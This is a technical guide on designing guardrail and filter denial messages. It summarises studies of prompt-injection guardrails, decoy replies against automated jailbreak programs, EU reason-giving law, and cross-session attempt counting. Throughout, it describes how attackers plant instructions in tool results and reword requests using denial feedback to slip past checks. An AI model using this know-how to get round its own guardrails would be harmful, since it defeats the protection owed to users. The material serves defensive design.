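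The FORK guardrail checks each tool call an agent proposes and each reply it drafts. When the guardrail rejects one, it adds a message to the transcript. The attacker can read the whole transcript and rewrite what reaches the agent, but can't see the guardrail's instructions or its private reasons.

The platform also records the user's original request when it arrives and passes this copy only to the guardrail, so the attacker can't change it. The operator describes the agent's job and what its tools do. Only these two sources can authorise a new action with real consequences. Tool results can only provide facts, such as the new rent.

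Man and colleagues call a message safe if it helps the agent complete the authorised task without raising the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. A message can therefore be safe even if the attacker learns something from it, as long as that information doesn't help them succeed.

### Three messages about the rent

In the rent example, the landlord's notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, and the attacker's planted line redirects the payment. The agent proposes a change to both the amount and the recipient, and the guardrail rejects it. Man and colleagues compare three possible messages:

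| Message | What the agent does | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| "This request can't be completed as-is." | Gives up on the rent increase | Learns only that the call failed |
| The recipient of a recurring payment must appear in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | Forges a second record |
| The last rent payment was transaction 7, and the request covers changing its amount but not its recipient | Changes only the amount | Finds no condition that a false claim could meet |

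The third message reveals that the recipient caused the denial. This doesn't help an attacker much, because the guardrail checks the recipient against the user's recorded request.

They also ran this scenario five times with a fixed message and five times with messages the guardrail had learned to write. With the fixed message, the agent never raised the rent. In the run the paper prints, it advised the user to check the notice and reported that it had changed nothing. With the learned messages, it raised the rent correctly in four of the five runs.

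Man and colleagues picked this scenario to illustrate recovery, so four out of five isn't a typical rate. The agent also made different mistakes in the two printed runs. With the fixed message, it tried to send the rent to the attacker, while with the learned messages, it tried to change a Spotify subscription and the guardrail identified which transaction was the rent.

That reply included the landlord's account number, which was harmless because the agent had already listed the transactions in the transcript. If the guardrail had taken the number from a private record, the reply would have revealed it to the attacker.

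### How the guardrail learns from its own messages

Man and colleagues wrote 65 pairs of training tasks, each with one harmless and one harmful task set in the same simulated environment with the same tools. For example, the harmless task of raising a rent payment and the harmful task of redirecting it both use the tool that edits scheduled payments. A guardrail that blocked every use of this tool would stop the harmful task but also the harmless one.

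The attacker gets five attempts at each harmful task and keeps notes on them, including every message from the guardrail. After each attempt, a program checks what happened in the simulated environment rather than relying on what the agent or the attacker claims.

A language model then compares the attempts. If an attack succeeded after a rejection, either the guardrail approved something it shouldn't have or its rejection message revealed too much. If the harmless task succeeded after a rejection, the message was probably useful. Another step turns these lessons into written instructions for the guardrail, some about decisions and some about messages. The models don't change, so an operator can read everything the guardrail has learned.

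The attacker improves in the same way, using only what a real attacker could see. The guardrail also has to face earlier versions of the attacker, because a fix for the newest attack could reopen an old gap.

One of the learned instructions covers confidential lists, such as a list of approved destinations. The message may state that the user's destination isn't approved. It mustn't name or count the approved ones, or comment on any other destination, because a series of such comments would reveal the list.

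On the training pairs, the guardrail's first update cut average attack success from 51.0% to 36.5%, and the second cut it to 32.7%. Two more updates brought no further gain, so Man and colleagues used the version from the second update.

### Explanations that helped the attacker

A later test of the guardrail used new scenarios and a different language model as the attacker. A legitimate task or an attack counted as successful if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

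| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Learned decisions and messages | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Explanations under hand-written rules raised attack success by 9 percentage points but utility under attack by only 1.5. If the comparison used all 474 scenarios of this type and they were independent, the margin of error on the 9 points is about 6 either way, so the increase is probably real. The learned version's attack success was 0.8 points higher than the fixed message's, but with the same margin of error, the true difference could be several points in either direction.

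The hand-written rules were sensible. They required the guardrail to describe a problem that others could check, without revealing how it had detected the problem or suggesting a step that an attacker could satisfy just by claiming something. Much of the advice later in this section is similar, but a language model writing its own messages under these rules still helped the attacker more than it helped the agent.

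The table doesn't show the effect of the learned messages alone, because the last version also makes better decisions. A further experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, separates the effect of the messages from that of the decisions. It measures the recovery rate, which is how often the agent still completed the legitimate task in attacked attempts that had at least one rejection.

| Guardrail | Recovery rate | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
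|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message, nothing learned | 38.5% | 64.0% | 22.8% |
| Fixed message, learned decisions | 58.1% | 60.1% | 22.6% |
| Learned messages and decisions | 79.2% | 86.1% | 22.1% |

With the same decision instructions, the learned messages raised the recovery rate by 21 points and utility under attack by 26, without increasing attack success. The agent also needed 19.0 tool calls per completed task instead of 25.8. This is the paper's best evidence that a message can help the agent without helping the attacker.

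The experiment didn't combine learned decisions with ordinary explanations, so the messages may not have needed to be learned. Most reasonable explanations may become safe once the decisions are good enough. One learned instruction is to keep rejecting an outcome the guardrail has already rejected, even if the request comes back reworded, in pieces or through another tool. If the guardrail follows this instruction reliably, knowing the reason for a block does little to help an attacker get a reworded request through.

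Each trained version comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between versions could be chance. In one variant, the training attacker saw a fixed string in place of the guardrail's messages, and attack success in the later test was 39.5%, about as high as with the hand-written rules. This suggests that the guardrail needs to train against an attacker who reads its messages, but another run might give a different result. The test attacker adapted only within a single attempt, so an attacker that studied the finished guardrail for weeks might do better.

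Averaged over three agents, the version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut attack success from 78.4% to 14.1%, with benign utility of 87%. The best competing guardrail reduced attack success to 55.0%. On another benchmark, with environments and tasks absent from training, attack success fell from 70.6% to 9.1%.

But FORK is a language model that judges whether the user authorised an action, and it runs once for every tool call and reply. The Heron filter only matches strings. It can't detect that a mail about "the bird project" does the same thing as the one it just blocked, so an explanation that is safe with FORK may be unsafe with the Heron filter.

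### A test in which explanations did no visible harm

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its guardrail uses a language model to answer five questions about each tool call, such as how risky it is, whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the user's request justifies the call's details. A fixed list of rules then turns the answers into a decision. For example, if the details aren't justified, the guardrail denies the call whatever the other answers are.

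One experiment tested three kinds of feedback on 70 attack cases that trigger denials. The structured version gave a reason, the generic one read "Tool call denied", and the silent one gave no feedback.

| Feedback | Tasks completed | Attack success rate | Recovery after a denial | Cases with repeated denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reason | 60.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Generic | 52.9% | 0% | 32.5% | 70.0% |
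| Silent | 50.0% | 2.9% | 34.9% | 76.7% |

The last two columns include only cases with a denial. Users completed 42 tasks with a structured reason and 37 with a generic denial, a difference that could easily be chance. Attack success differed by two cases.

Ma and colleagues' test used five fixed attack templates from AgentDojo, which plant the same text whatever the guardrail replies. It therefore shows whether structured reasons help the agent, but not whether they help an attacker who can read them and adapt.

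Zero out of 70 is weak evidence even about fixed attacks. The true rate could still be about 4%, and in the main test only 2.85% of attacks succeeded against the same model with no guardrail. The model may be more vulnerable in cases that trigger denials, but 70 cases are too few to tell.

Man and colleagues' results show how much fixed attacks can understate the risk. One competing guardrail that returns its analysis to the agent had an attack success rate of 5.3% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 54.6% against the adaptive attacker. (The adaptive attacker could also rewrite the user's messages and had five attempts instead of one, so reading the explanations accounts for only part of this gap.)

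The fixed rules may still partly explain the better result. When a call's details don't match the request, the feedback identifies the mismatch and includes an instruction to continue only with what the user asked for. This resembles the third rent message. The attacker in this study can't change the user's request, so learning the reason for a denial doesn't give the attacker a way to satisfy the rule.

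Ma and colleagues also tested the guardrail against an attacker who knows the rule. They gave it 95 harmful calls together with planted text that described all five questions, revealed which answers lead to approval and told the model to give those answers. The text changed the answer about risk in 16.8% of cases, but the guardrail approved none of the calls. The question about details would have been enough on its own to block all 95.

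That is good evidence that some rules can withstand disclosure, although the test used only one planted text, with no revisions after each failure. A persistent attacker might also benefit from the guardrail's inconsistency. When Ma and colleagues submitted 50 authorisation queries 20 times each, the final decision was the same every time for only 42% of the queries. These weren't specifically harmful calls, so the figure doesn't show how often a harmful call would get through on a later try.

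The two studies differ in the attacker, the rules, the models and the number of attempts, so they don't contradict each other. Neither tested fixed rules against an attacker who reads each denial and tries again.

### What honest agents lose without a reason

Other studies measure only the benefit to the agent. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses formally verified rules, compared denials with and without feedback. With feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 across five models, and agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Feedback can help an agent recover only if the agent can meet the missing requirement.

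*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that use a model to predict an action's consequences before allowing it. One condition kept the guardrail's risk judgment but removed the explanation, the risk score and the suggested next step. On a benchmark of office-style digital tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash then completed less of its work but scored higher on safety. Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both.

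Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark about the folders in the workspace. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose by 3.5 points out of 100 and the completion score fell by 10.5. So a guardrail can look safer with useless messages, perhaps partly because agents that do less have fewer chances to break a rule. In an extreme case, they reversed the predictions, and Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

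The results show that an operator who removes explanations should check how much legitimate work still gets done, because the safety score may not reflect the loss. No attacker read these messages, so the results don't measure how much an explanation would reveal to one.

### Write the messages in advance

The operator of a pattern-based scanner can write a few fixed messages and send the same one after every block of a given kind. This is an advantage over a guardrail that composes its own messages. A fixed message reveals nothing about a particular mail except that the mail triggered it, and the operator can test the message before anyone sees it.

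The four rules below draw largely on the instructions that Man and colleagues gave their guardrail. The Heron filter shows where each rule works and where it doesn't.

### Point to what the request already authorises

Suppose the employee asks the company's purchasing agent to get a quote for 400 housings by May, and the agent drafts an email that also describes the Heron prototype. A guardrail that can see her request could reply, "The request covers getting a quote for 400 housings by May, not describing the project." The agent can then delete the description and send the rest. If an attacker planted an instruction to describe the project, the reply gives them no way to change what she asked for.

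The rule works less well when the employee writes the mail herself, because the filter has no separate request to compare the mail with. If the filter replies "You may send the quantity and the date", she can work out by elimination that the problem is "the Heron prototype", which is almost as much as she would learn from "matched 'Heron'".

A fixed sentence about the policy avoids this: "Quotes to suppliers may contain a part number, a quantity and a date." It is the same after every block, whichever word matched. She may still guess, as she could after a bare "Blocked". The sentence doesn't help the colleague with the pond, since she isn't asking for a quote.

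### Offer a next step that is safe for anyone to take

The message can direct the employee to the supplier form. Someone trying to leak the codename can follow the same advice, but the form has no field for it. The message can give the colleague a reference number and the address of a mail desk that reviews mistaken blocks.

A suggested step shouldn't count as permission. In *HALO* (2026), a system that controls agents' actions, a denial can include a record of why the action failed, which part the agent may replace and how. The record gives the agent no authority, and the revised action has to pass every check again. Likewise, the company should still check what people enter in the form, and when the mail desk releases an email, the release should cover only the text someone has read.

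The step that a denial suggests also has to be possible. In a simulated household task from Zhao and colleagues, an agent proposed pouring water next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked it and suggested switching the strip off first, but the strip had no switch. The agent tried to switch it off, failed, and proposed pouring again. This time the guardrail rated the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and let the agent pour, although the strip was still live. If the link to the supplier form is broken, the employee may also go back to her original mail, and she is more likely than the agent to think of a nickname.

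It is easy to write a suggestion that only forbids something. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a sample denial that explains that the action would send out sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, then adds, "Do not send email to external addresses." This should stop the agent from repeating the call, but it doesn't tell the agent how to finish the task. An attacker could also infer that an internal address might work. If the task allows it, "Show the result to the user instead" would be more useful and reveal less.

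### Don't name a condition that a mere claim can meet

Suppose a denial reads, "Blocked unless the recipient has signed a confidentiality agreement." If the filter checks this by looking for a statement in the mail, anyone can get past it by adding the statement. Asking the sender to confirm that the mail contains no project information has the same weakness. It might make an absent-minded employee look again, but it won't stop someone who is willing to lie.

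The operator can test a denial message by asking whether a dishonest sender could do what it requires just by typing. The message passes if she couldn't. "This address isn't approved for Heron staff" passes as long as she can't edit the list of approved addresses.

Some of the agents in *LEANGUARD* recovered from a denial by getting confirmation. This is safe only if the confirmation comes from the real user through a channel that the attacker can't write to. Man and colleagues consider an attacker who can rewrite the user's messages, so their guardrail's instructions forbid asking for confirmation.

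The mail desk has to follow this rule as well. If the colleague writes that her heron is a real bird, the person at the desk should read the blocked mail rather than rely on her description. Otherwise people will soon learn that writing "it's about a real bird" gets mail released.

### Keep the matched rule in the operator's log

FORK decides first, then writes a precise record for the operator and a short public message. The record may include confidential facts, but the message must not reveal the rule, the detection method, a threshold or a private value.

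For the Heron filter, the log would contain the rule `project-codenames`, the match "Heron" and a reference number, while the sender would see only the number. The number should be random, because a reference like `CODENAME-0417` would reveal the rule. This is worse for the colleague, who now has to wait for the mail desk instead of spotting the mistake herself.

Differences between messages can also disclose protected facts. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an agent that tries to read a password file. "Permission denied" reveals that the file exists, because a missing file would return "file not found". An agent following planted instructions could then email this fact to the attacker in a sentence that looks harmless. If the company's document search replies "access denied" for Heron and "no such project" for every other bird, anyone can find the codename by trying bird names. The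 search should give the same reply in both cases, such as "no documents available to you under that name".

For repeated denials, Man and colleagues tell their guardrail to either add a useful new fact or briefly state that its position hasn't changed, rather than repeat an explanation. The Heron filter should never add a fact, because a sender could collect a new clue with every block.

### The new Heron message

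With these rules, the company might send the following after every block:

> This email was not sent because it needs a check before it leaves the company. If it's for a supplier quote, you can use the quote form. If you think the block is a mistake, you can forward reference 7K2Q to the mail desk.

| Message | Employee who needs a quote | Colleague with the pond | Sender who wants to leak the codename |
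|---|---|---|---|
| "Blocked" | Gives up or starts guessing | Gives up or starts guessing | Has to search for the trigger |
| "Blocked: matched 'Heron'" | Uses a nickname | Sees the mistake and asks for an exception | Replaces the word |
| "Confirm that this mail contains no project information" | Confirms | Confirms | Confirms |
| The new message | Uses the form | Forwards the reference number | Has to search for the trigger |

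The new message is at level 2 on the five-level scale, the same as a bare "Blocked", and it doesn't tell the colleague that the company has a secret project. It doesn't make the filter any harder to evade, since anyone who thinks of using a nickname can still get past it. But it gives honest senders a better option than guessing.

### Signs that a message reveals too little or too much

When denials reveal too little, people and agents abandon legitimate tasks, as the agent did with the rent. The log then shows a block with nothing after it, just as it would for a stopped attack, so the operator can easily mistake the abandoned task for a success. The operator can check by asking a few of the blocked senders whether they still needed to send the mail.

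Agents may also repeat a blocked action. In *LEANGUARD*, the smallest model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions with bare denials, and 144 calls for 104 actions with feedback. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in locked-down environments. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 network denials, while runs that lacked a system privilege averaged 1.4 privilege denials. A long series of denials may therefore come from an honest agent that hasn't understood that the network is closed.

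When denial messages reveal too much, the log contains a series of near-misses, each changing only the detail that the last denial mentioned. In one of Man and colleagues' examples, a user asks about flights and car hire, and the attacker adds a request to create a calendar event. The guardrail rejects the event with the explanation that the user asked only for travel information. The attacker then resends the calendar request with a different time, as if it were a new message from the user.

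FORK rejected this too, because the recorded request still didn't mention a calendar. The attacker never got the event created in five attempts, but the agent completed the travel task in only three of them. A filter that checks wording has no recorded request to check against, so one of the near-misses will probably get through.

The Heron filter's log might show that the employee's mail bounced and that the filter delivered the same mail ten minutes later with one word changed. A report that counts every delivery after a block as a recovery would count this leak as a success. The colleague's mail, which is a real recovery, might look the same in the log if she changed "heron" to "bird".

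Someone therefore has to read a sample of the mails that got through after a block and sort the legitimate ones from the leaks. If few legitimate senders get their mail through after a block, the denial probably reveals too little. If leaks become more common after the company changes the wording, the denial may reveal too much. But real leaks are rare and easy to miss, so the company shouldn't wait for them before having its own tester use the denial to try to get past the filter.

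## Decide when to withhold the reason, mislead, or explain in full

The Heron company's new message tells the sender that the filter stopped the mail but withholds the reason. The company could instead mislead the sender by showing "Sent" and dropping the mail, or explain in full which rule the mail broke, what triggered it and how to contest the decision.

If the block is a mistake, a full explanation inconveniences the sender least. The colleague with the pond sees at once that the filter mistook a bird for a project. The harm falls on the company instead, because the explanation tells her that the project exists. If the company withholds the reason, she spends a few minutes forwarding a reference number, and the mail desk spends a few more reading her mail. If the filter falsely shows "Sent", she waits for a contractor who never received her message, and may well blame him. Nobody reports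 the mistake, so the rule keeps dropping other people's mail.

*An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023), a legal analysis of how platforms hide posts, distinguishes notifying people of a sanction from explaining the reason for it. A sender who is notified without an explanation can still complain, but a misled sender doesn't know there is anything to complain about. An operator therefore needs a good reason to mislead, and the best one available concerns attacks that run with almost no human help.

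### Why predictable refusals help an automated attacker

*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) studies programs that search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Each program writes a batch of prompts and sends them to the target model. A second model, the attacker's judge, scores each answer for signs of success. The program keeps the promising prompts as candidates and uses them to write the next batch. A person can check a few candidates, but this takes time, so the attacker relies on the judge to pick them.

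Suppose a guardrail misses 5% of harmful answers and replaces the rest with a refusal, and the judge fails to recognise 10% of real successes. The analysis assumes the worst case for the defender, in which every prompt would produce a harmful answer without the guardrail.

1. A harmful answer gets past the guardrail with probability 0.05, and the judge recognises it with probability 0.90. Each attempt therefore has a 4.5% chance of giving the attacker a real success.
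2. The other 95% of answers are refusals. They are so predictable that the judge discards them all.
3. Every candidate that remains is real, so the attacker needs to check only one.
4. By the formula for repeated attempts, the attacker has a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts, and the chance approaches 100% as the number grows.

The result holds even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as the chance of finding a candidate stays above a fixed minimum during the search. It doesn't hold for a request that the guardrail blocks in every wording.

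The analysis also assumes that the guardrail and the judge make their mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, the judge discards the answers that the guardrail missed. One simulation of 100 attempts used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the guardrail. The upper bound on the attacker's success was at least 94.7% with each of five other judges, but 0.1% when Llama Guard 3 was also the judge.

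### How false successes limit the attacker

Now suppose the guardrail replaces a harmful answer with a decoy, a text that sounds cooperative but contains nothing usable, and the judge accepts 80% of decoys. Each attempt still has a 4.5% chance of producing a real success that the judge recognises. It also has a chance of 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of producing a decoy that the judge accepts. Let $\beta_D$ be the guardrail's miss rate, $\beta_A$ the judge's miss rate and $\gamma$ the share of decoys that the judge accepts. The share of candidates that are real is then

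$$\eta = \frac{\beta_D(1-\beta_A)}{\beta_D(1-\beta_A)+\gamma(1-\beta_D)} = \frac{0.045}{0.045+0.76} \approx 5.6\%.$$

An attacker who can check only one candidate has at most a 5.6% chance of success, however many prompts the program sends, because more prompts add real successes and decoys in the same proportion. With $K$ checks, the limit is $1-(1-\eta)^K$, where $\eta$ is the limit for one check.

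| Change to the example | Upper bound on success |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| The guardrail misses 1% instead of 5% | 1.1% |
| The guardrail misses 50% | 53% |
| The judge accepts 8% of decoys instead of 80% | 37% |
| The attacker checks 5 candidates | 25% |
| The attacker checks 20 candidates | 68% |

So decoys add little when the detector is poor. The pattern-based scanner in Maiorano's test missed 98% of rewordings, which would put the bound at about 98% too.

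The bound applies to one round of prompts. If the attacker checks one candidate in each of ten independent rounds, the chance of at least one success rises to about 44%. Real rounds aren't independent, because the program builds each batch on the last. If it wrongly counts a decoy as a success, later batches may go in a useless direction. Soosahabi and Namsani leave this effect for future work.

They did examine how an attacker might respond, by combining six judges. The most lenient rule accepted 71% of decoys and missed 3% of real successes, while the strictest accepted only 8% of decoys but missed 18% of real successes. They present this as a trade-off, but by their own figures the strictest rule is better for the attacker. With a guardrail that misses 5%, it raises the bound from 6.7% to 35% for one check, and from 29% to 88% for five. The attacker can make up for the extra missed successes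 by sending more prompts, which the analysis doesn't count against the attacker.

### Three attack programs against decoys

Soosahabi and Namsani also ran three published attack programs, each with the same 50 harmful goals, against Vicuna, an older chat model, and against a model modified to rarely refuse. Llama Guard 3 screened the answers, and the system replaced harmful ones with either a refusal or a decoy.

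The decoys start with a cooperative sentence, continue with a harmless passage built from the shuffled words of the request, and end with a question. Soosahabi and Namsani also tried asking the modified model to write misleading answers, but some of these were actually harmful.

The table gives the number of validated successes out of 50.

| Attack program | Target | With refusals | With decoys |
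|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 10 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | Modified model | 10 | 1 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 5 | 0 |
| PAIR | Modified model | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 3 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Modified model | 8 | 0 |

In total, successes in 300 runs fell from 41 to 1. The programs reported more successes with decoys than with refusals, 217 compared with 84, but 207 of the 217 were decoys and another nine were harmless for other reasons. Each program stops when its judge reports a success, so GPTFuzz stopped after fewer than seven attempts on average, instead of 34 or more. An attacker who checked the result, found a decoy and restarted the program would probably succeed more often than the table suggests.

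Even with refusals, the programs succeeded in only 6–20% of runs, because they stopped after at most 50 attempts (20 rounds for AutoDAN-Turbo). The experiments therefore support the claim that decoys disrupt these programs, but they don't test the prediction that success becomes nearly certain as the search gets longer.

In a further test on Vicuna, PAIR's judge was told that the target might return decoys, and PAIR accepted a success only if two of three repeated answers passed. It still accepted 35 decoys, but it also found two real successes, compared with five when the guardrail refused openly. With 50 goals, that difference could easily be chance, so it isn't clear how much protection remains once the attacker expects decoys.

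### Where misleading fails

The bound depends on checks taking a lot of time or resources, and Soosahabi and Namsani exclude attacks whose results anyone can verify directly and easily. For example, an attacker who tries to redirect the rent can look at the bank account, and the employee who wants to tell a supplier about Heron can phone him. Decoys are better suited to harmful instructions that take expertise to assess.

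A bigger problem is that decoys also mislead honest senders. The same detections trigger refusals and decoys, so decoys don't increase the number of mistakes, but they make each mistake worse. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and the guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.4% of honest requests, the rate Anthropic measured for its programming agent. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 attacks and about 400 honest requests, so about four out of five decoys go to honest senders.

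Waiting for several detections before sending a decoy would spare many of these people. But the colleague with the pond might resend her mail five times, and the filter would make the same mistake each time. Soosahabi and Namsani didn't study the effect on honest users, but they write that such users may still need clear refusals.

Decoys can mislead honest agents too. An agent that receives a plausible but empty answer may treat its task as done, report success to the user and save the answer in its memory.

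The confusion also affects the operator's own staff. In *Stop returning the same "blocked" error from your agent guardrail*, Jain, who maintains a firewall for agents, describes a source that varied a malformed tool call about 1,400 times in one weekend. Jain recommends varying the replies, but warns that this makes false blocks harder to debug. This is one practitioner's unverified account. Only rewording a refusal should also do less than a decoy, because a judge that recognises refusals will discard every version.

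### The duty to give reasons under EU law

Some operators aren't free to choose. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires providers of hosting services to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for many restrictions. Hosting services store information that their users supply, and typical examples are forums, video sites and social networks.

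A provider must give the user the statement when it restricts their content, payments, account or access to the service because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. Restricting content includes removing it or ranking it lower. The provider must send the statement no later than the day the restriction begins, as long as it has the user's electronic contact details. The DSA exempts most small platforms from running a complaints system, but not from Article 17.

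The statement must contain at least:

- the type of restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed a report or the provider's own investigation
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the provider relies on, and why it thinks the content breaks it
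- how the user can contest the decision, through the provider's complaints system, an out-of-court dispute body or a court where these apply

Suppose a forum for pond owners demotes a post called "How do I get rid of a heron?" The statement might read:

> On 7 May, we lowered your post "How do I get rid of a heron?" in search results everywhere, with no end date. Our automated filter flagged it during a routine check. Section 4 of our terms bans encouraging harm to wild animals, and the post appears to be a question about how to kill one. You can complain to our moderators, take the case to a certified dispute body or go to court.

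This is level 3 on the scale of disclosure, because it names the kind of violation and explains it without quoting a pattern. Article 17 requires the statement to be as precise as reasonably possible and to let the user contest the decision effectively. If the poster can't tell which part of a long post caused the problem, the forum may have to identify it. Article 17 doesn't mention patterns, thresholds or matched words, and it doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

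Article 17 probably doesn't cover the Heron filter, since the company is checking its own staff's mail, not hosting content for users. A chatbot's refusal is harder to classify, because the article deals with restrictions on information the user provided. An operator should get legal advice before relying on either reading.

The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The DSA's explanatory notes, quoted in Prighter's *Recital 55*, connect this with intentional manipulation, such as the use of bots or fake accounts. As Leerssen points out, the exception doesn't cover political spam or bulk advertising that is annoying but not deceptive. An earlier EU regulation for business users is more flexible, because it lets a platform withhold reasons from a business that has repeatedly broken its terms. Article 17 also doesn't apply to certain official orders to remove illegal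 content.

### What this means for hidden demotion

Hidden demotion is a form of shadow-banning. A post's author may not notice it, because a demoted post looks much like an unpopular one. Leerssen concludes that Article 17 effectively prohibits the practice, with narrow exceptions.

It isn't always clear what counts as demotion, since every ranking puts some posts below others. Leerssen suggests that a platform demotes a post when a later check lowers its relevance score, for example because a classifier labels it as clickbait. This definition wouldn't cover changes to how the platform calculates relevance in the first place. Facebook, for example, once stopped counting "Angry" reactions, which it had found to correlate with disinformation. This lowered the reach of many posts without a separate penalty for any of them.

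An Amsterdam court applied Article 17 to hidden demotion in July 2024. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes how the legal scholar Danny Mekić posted criticism on X of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. X's system wrongly associated the post with such material and removed his account from search suggestions. Mekić found out from other users. A month after he complained, X sent a general statement about its policy, and its lawyers did not confirm the restriction until January 2024.

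X argued that giving reasons in such cases would be disproportionate, but the court found no such general exception in Article 17. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court also found X's first two replies too vague. Anyone can test a search, so Mekić could show that his account was missing from the results. A user whose posts are only ranked lower would find that harder to prove.

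Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that a platform can't secretly demote trolls if it has to tell them. That fairly describes the result, and the DSA makes no exception for trolls.

Data protection law may require operators outside Article 17 to disclose restrictions. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a court in Ghent ruled against Meta for failing to disclose that it made automated decisions, how they worked and what they meant for the user. Leerssen reports that the court awarded about €27,279 in damages to a Belgian member of the European Parliament.

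More recent developments mostly confirm the duty to inform users. In September 2025, a Berlin court repeatedly cited the DSA in a case about LinkedIn's removal of Covid-19 posts. As Brussels Signal's *EC denies Digital Services Act is behind LinkedIn censorship* (2025) reports, the European Commission responded that the DSA requires platforms to provide transparency and a right to appeal, but not to remove specific content.

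Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has also required very large platforms to give media providers their reasons and 24 hours to respond before restricting content under the platform's terms, according to a Commission reply published by the European Parliament.

RealClearWorld's *Germany's Censorship, 2026 Style* (2026) takes a recent German ruling as a sign that platforms will increasingly limit the reach of content instead of removing it. If so, more disputes will depend on whether users knew about the restriction.

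### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The case for secrecy is that persistent rule-breakers who find out about a block can reword the message or open a new account. Giving reasons for millions of decisions is also expensive. Leerssen doubts that secrecy is as necessary as platforms claim, because outsiders can't check these claims and secrecy also protects platforms from bad press.

In Man and colleagues' test of guardrails, ordinary explanations raised attack success by nine points. This supports withholding details of the rule, but it doesn't show that hiding the block itself helps.

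Hidden demotion may fool honest users more often than spammers. A professional spammer can check every post from a second account and move to a new account once the posts are demoted. An honest user has little reason to suspect anything and keeps writing posts that hardly anyone sees.

The first reason to explain a restriction is to help correct errors, since users can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since the DSA took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, about 50 million. Out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These aren't error rates for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

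Explanations also expose inconsistent rules. YouTube creators once couldn't tell which of their videos had lost advertising revenue. In 2018, YouTube began showing the status of each video, and creators could then compare decisions and criticise those that seemed discriminatory. The criticism was unpleasant for YouTube, but operators need such comparisons if they want to find out where a filter is unfair.

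The public can scrutinize a filter without seeing its patterns. The DSA provides for a public database of platforms' decisions and statements of reasons, and *Beyond Removal* (2025) used it to study how platforms reduce visibility. Many providers must also report each year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. An operator with no such duty can publish the same figures, which help outsiders judge the filter but don't help anyone reword a particular request. The individual statements need more care. If every statement in a public database quoted the matched words, an attacker could assemble much of the word list from them.

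For most filters, then, the operator should always tell the sender about a block and give enough of a reason to contest it. Decoys make sense only if the guardrail rarely misses an attack, the attacker can't easily check the result, and few honest people will receive them.

### Choose by sender, harm and duty

The operator should check the legal duty first, because it can rule out the other options. If two rows apply and the operator can't tell which sender it is dealing with, the more open reply is usually safer for honest users.

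| Likely sender | Harm if the request gets through | Legal duty to give reasons | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff sending company mail | Moderate, such as a leaked codename | Probably none under Article 17, but check data protection and employment law | Admit the block, withhold the match, and offer a permitted alternative and human review |
| Anyone facing a rule that rewording can't satisfy | Any | With or without a duty | Explain in full, unless the rule contains a secret |
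| User of a forum or platform covered by the DSA | Any | Article 17 | Send a full statement of reasons, but keep patterns and thresholds in the log |
| Media provider on a very large platform | Any | Article 17 and the European Media Freedom Act | Give reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting content under the platform's terms |
| Bots posting deceptive advertising in bulk | Low for each post | Exempt from Article 17 | Remove or demote without notice, and review a sample for mistakes |
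| Program sending many jailbreaks to a chatbot | Severe, but slow to verify | None, if legal advice confirms this | Consider decoys, with a person reviewing the flagged accounts |
| Anyone requesting an action with a visible result, such as a payment | Severe | Depends on the service | Block openly, and don't name a condition that a false claim could meet |
| Unknown sender with a single suspicious request | Severe | None | Send a generic block with a way to reach a person |

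## Count attempts across sessions and accounts

The Heron filter's count of blocks resets at midnight, so an employee who stops at four blocks a day, one short of the limit, can make about a thousand failed attempts in a working year without triggering the delay.

Researchers call a defence stateful if it judges a request together with earlier ones. The daily count is a simple stateful defence, and the company needs a better one. The company has to decide whose requests to count together, which denials to treat as attempts at the same thing, how many to tolerate, and how to respond.

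### Choose whose requests to count together

| Unit | What it catches | Who can avoid it | Whom it treats unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Attempts spread over several sessions | Anyone with a second account | People who share a login |
| Payment method | Several accounts paid for with one card | Anyone with several cards | Families and small firms with one card |
| Organisation | Colleagues who pass on tips | Anyone who works from outside it | Everyone in a large organisation |
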